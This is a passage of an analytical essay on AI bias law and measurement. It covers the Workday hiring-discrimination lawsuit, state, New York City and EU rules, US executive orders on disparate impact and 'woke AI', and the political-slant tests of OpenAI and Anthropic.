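The best evidence would be a comparison of how the tools score different groups. Workday has tested its tools for bias, but on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that it could keep the test data from the applicants. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain the ruling in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday said that its lawyers had selected the data, that the tests were done to obtain legal advice, and that it had not given the data to any regulator. Attorney-client privilege therefore protected the data. Workday had mentioned the tests in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler held that this did not oblige it to hand over the data. A company can therefore tell its customers that it tests for bias without disclosing the results.

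Maatman and his colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of their bias testing for this reason. Kleinberg and colleagues had hoped that companies would instead have to open their data to inspection. Still, privilege has some merit, because a company that had to give every bad result to its opponents might decide not to test, and then it would not find the bias it needed to fix.

The applicants also asked for the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. Beeler refused, because Workday has no legal right to demand those records from its customers whenever it likes. Some customers had told the applicants to get the records from Workday, and she encouraged the two sides to sort this out. She ordered Workday to hand over its official reports on the make-up of its workforce, since it uses the same tools in its own hiring. Those reports may suggest what Workday knew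 about possible disparities, but data on one company's staff can't show how the tools treat applicants to thousands of others.

On 14 September 2026 the applicants asked Judge Lin to certify nationwide classes for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday answered on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes those classes, and the other asks her to break up the age group. Workday argues that it only sells software, and that its customers made all the disputed decisions. It says that two companies built the three disputed features on different data, and that each of its more than 11,500 customers decides whether to turn them on and how to set them up. For most of the 15,000 people who have joined the age group, it says, "there is no evidence" that its AI ever scored them.

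Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained don't include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. If so, by November 2026, nearly four years into the case, the applicants had identified a practice but had not yet shown that it disadvantaged older people or caused anyone's rejection. Workday had not shown that its tools were fair, either.

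Workday also points out that people in the group report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people join such a lawsuit when employers have rejected them. Suppose employers without the feature interview 30% of younger applicants and 24% of older ones, while otherwise similar employers with the feature interview 30% and 18%. The feature would then have doubled the gap from 6 percentage points to 12. But most older applicants would get no interview from either kind of employer, so those who join the lawsuit would describe much the same experience with both. Detecting the difference would require the ages and results of all the applicants, including the successful ones.

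Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, each member will have to sue alone, and few people can afford an expert on machine learning to dispute one rejection. Workday would then avoid most of the claims without anyone having measured what its software does.

### States, New York City and the European Union

Workday says that employers make the decisions, though an employer might equally say that the software did. Since 1 October 2026, a Connecticut law, SB 5, has barred employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) calls this provision the strictest of its kind in any American state. Its practical effect may be modest, because Lin had already written that employers can't escape federal law by delegating hiring, and an applicant in Connecticut still has to prove the discrimination.

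Colorado's more ambitious 2024 act would have required employers that use high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. It defined discrimination to include unequal impact as well as unequal treatment, and it made an exception for companies using a system to widen their applicant pool and increase diversity. Its sponsors evidently believed that companies can foresee and reduce much of the bias in their systems. But the act did not specify a measure of fairness or an acceptable gap, so a company whose tool had equal precision and unequal error rates across groups could not have known whether it had done enough. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before the duty of care took effect, so no court had to decide how much care was reasonable.

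New York City's Local Law 144 specifies how to measure bias in automated hiring tools but doesn't limit how much is allowed. Employers that use these tools must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and race. If a tool selects 20% of men and 13% of women, the auditor divides the lower rate by the higher and reports an impact ratio of 0.65. That is well below the four-fifths level that federal guidelines treat as a warning sign, but the employer can still use the tool under the city's law, which leaves it to applicants, journalists and lawyers to react. The audits also leave out age and disability, so they would not have tested two of Mobley's three claims.

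An employer that ignores the law risks a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day, as Mills notes, but only if it is caught. The city department responsible for enforcement reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Employers can also decide for themselves that the law doesn't apply to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement, and an employer can say that its recruiters make their own decisions.

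The European Union's AI Act applies earlier, while a supplier is building the system. Article 10 requires suppliers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring tools, to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate steps against them. The data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. Suppliers may use sensitive information such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when artificial or anonymous data would not work.

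These rules are closest to the view that bias is a fault engineers can find and repair. They focus mainly on datasets, a tendency Balayn and Gürses criticized in European policy. Even with complete and perfectly representative records, the American health score would have underestimated how ill Black patients were, because it predicted spending instead of illness. Another clause of Article 10 might have exposed this problem, since it requires suppliers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. An inspector could then have questioned the assumption that spending measures need.

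The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date these duties would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were not ready.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact when they enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In the order, the government sides with the critics of correction, arguing that a company that can be held liable for unequal results will protect itself by taking race into account, so a rule against discrimination ends up encouraging it.

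The danger is real for an employer that hires to match a quota. It is smaller for one that searches among equally accurate models, as Black and colleagues recommend, because the employer uses race only to test the models, and the chosen model scores every applicant by the same rule. The order does not distinguish between these responses, and calls for agencies to drop the theory that gives companies a legal reason for either.

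The agencies have acted on it. The EEOC told its staff to close their remaining disparate impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began to remove disparate impact from the rules on fair lending, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. A lender that charges Black borrowers more without intending to therefore has less to fear from federal regulators than it did when Bartlett and colleagues published their findings.

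But an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and individuals can still sue under it, as Mobley has. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says that even before the order, the EEOC had not brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI, although it had filed a brief in support of Mobley. When Lin ruled in March 2026 that applicants can bring disparate impact claims over age, she gave weight to the EEOC's long-standing view that they can.

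The greater loss may be of evidence, because the EEOC can demand an employer's records while it investigates a complaint, before anyone sues. Private applicants have to persuade a judge first, and the dispute over Workday's data shows how little they may get. The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy and Executive Order 14365 would go further and use federal law against states that still want to regulate unequal results.

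### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The government still addresses some kinds of bias. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applies to the language models that federal agencies buy. It covers political bias and models that put diversity ahead of accuracy. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, as Gemini had done the year before.

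The order requires models to be truthful when someone asks for facts or analysis, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Neutrality here depends largely on the developer's intentions, because the rule bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model that leans to one side because of its training text would seem to satisfy this rule, even if its answers were just as lopsided as those of a deliberately steered model. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and gives no example from the political right.

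In December 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-26-04, on how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must put the two principles into their contracts for language models. They must also obtain basic documents from the supplier, including its acceptable use policy, a description of the model and guidance for users, and users must have a way to report bad answers. The guidance doesn't set a test that a model has to pass, so agencies don't have to measure neutrality, but two agencies could disagree about the same model. A supplier that loses a contract for breaking the principles may have to pay for removing the model, which gives suppliers a reason to be cautious about any answer an official might dislike.

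### Two companies' tests of political slant

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a way to measure political slant. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes OpenAI's test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. OpenAI wrote each topic's questions from several positions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and had another model grade the answers for five faults: expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side when the user had not asked for that, inflaming the user's feelings, dismissing the user's point of view, and refusing to engage without good reason.

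Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with one request in each pair written from a left-leaning perspective and the other from a right-leaning one. A model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and willing. Anthropic separately counted how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model being tested refused.

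The same answer can be biased under one definition and fair under the other. Suppose a user asks, "Why won't Congress raise the minimum wage when so many workers can't live on it?" The model replies with four confident paragraphs about business lobbying and never mentions the argument that some workers could lose their jobs if the minimum rose. By OpenAI's standard this answer is biased, because the user asked for an explanation and got only one side's account.

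For a paired test, an engineer would add a question from the other side, such as "Why does Congress keep talking about raising the minimum wage when so many small firms can't afford it?" If the model replies with four equally confident paragraphs about union lobbying and never mentions low-paid workers, the two answers match in length, effort and tone. The model then gets full marks on Anthropic's main measure of even-handedness, although it would lose marks on Anthropic's separate count of opposing views. Both answers would be rated as biased under OpenAI's test.

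Two answers can also be fair individually but unequal when compared. Suppose the model answers the first question with 600 careful words on both sides of the debate, and the second with 100 words that are just as balanced. Neither answer has any of OpenAI's five faults, but a grader who saw both would notice that the liberal question got a more thorough answer. Judging answers one at a time tests whether a user got a fair account, while comparing pairs tests whether users with different politics got the same service. Both seem reasonable to want from a chatbot, and a company that trains its model to pass one test may do little to improve its results on the other.

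Under the government's order, the answer about business lobbying could be acceptable if the model learned to blame business from its training text, without any developer intending it. If engineers trained the model to do so, they broke the rule against partisan judgements, even though the user would have read the same words.

Both companies reported good results by their own definitions. OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias. Most questions to ChatGPT aren't about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If 1% of all answers were about politics, one biased answer in 10,000 would be one in 100 of the political ones. OpenAI also found that strongly worded liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

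Anthropic tested its competitors' models as well as its own, and published its questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%). OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic separately measured how often the models acknowledged opposing views, which is closer to OpenAI's idea of balance. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28%, despite their similar scores for even-handedness. All these models are now more than a year old, and gaps of a point or two probably meant little even when they were tested, because the results depend on how the engineers phrased the questions and which model did the grading.

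Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let the public judge slant. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), they asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less slanted. One advantage of defining fairness by public perception is that no AI company controls the definition. But readers can see slant in a true statement if one party likes it more than the other does, so a company that trained its models to please such a panel would have a reason to soften facts that half the panel disliked.
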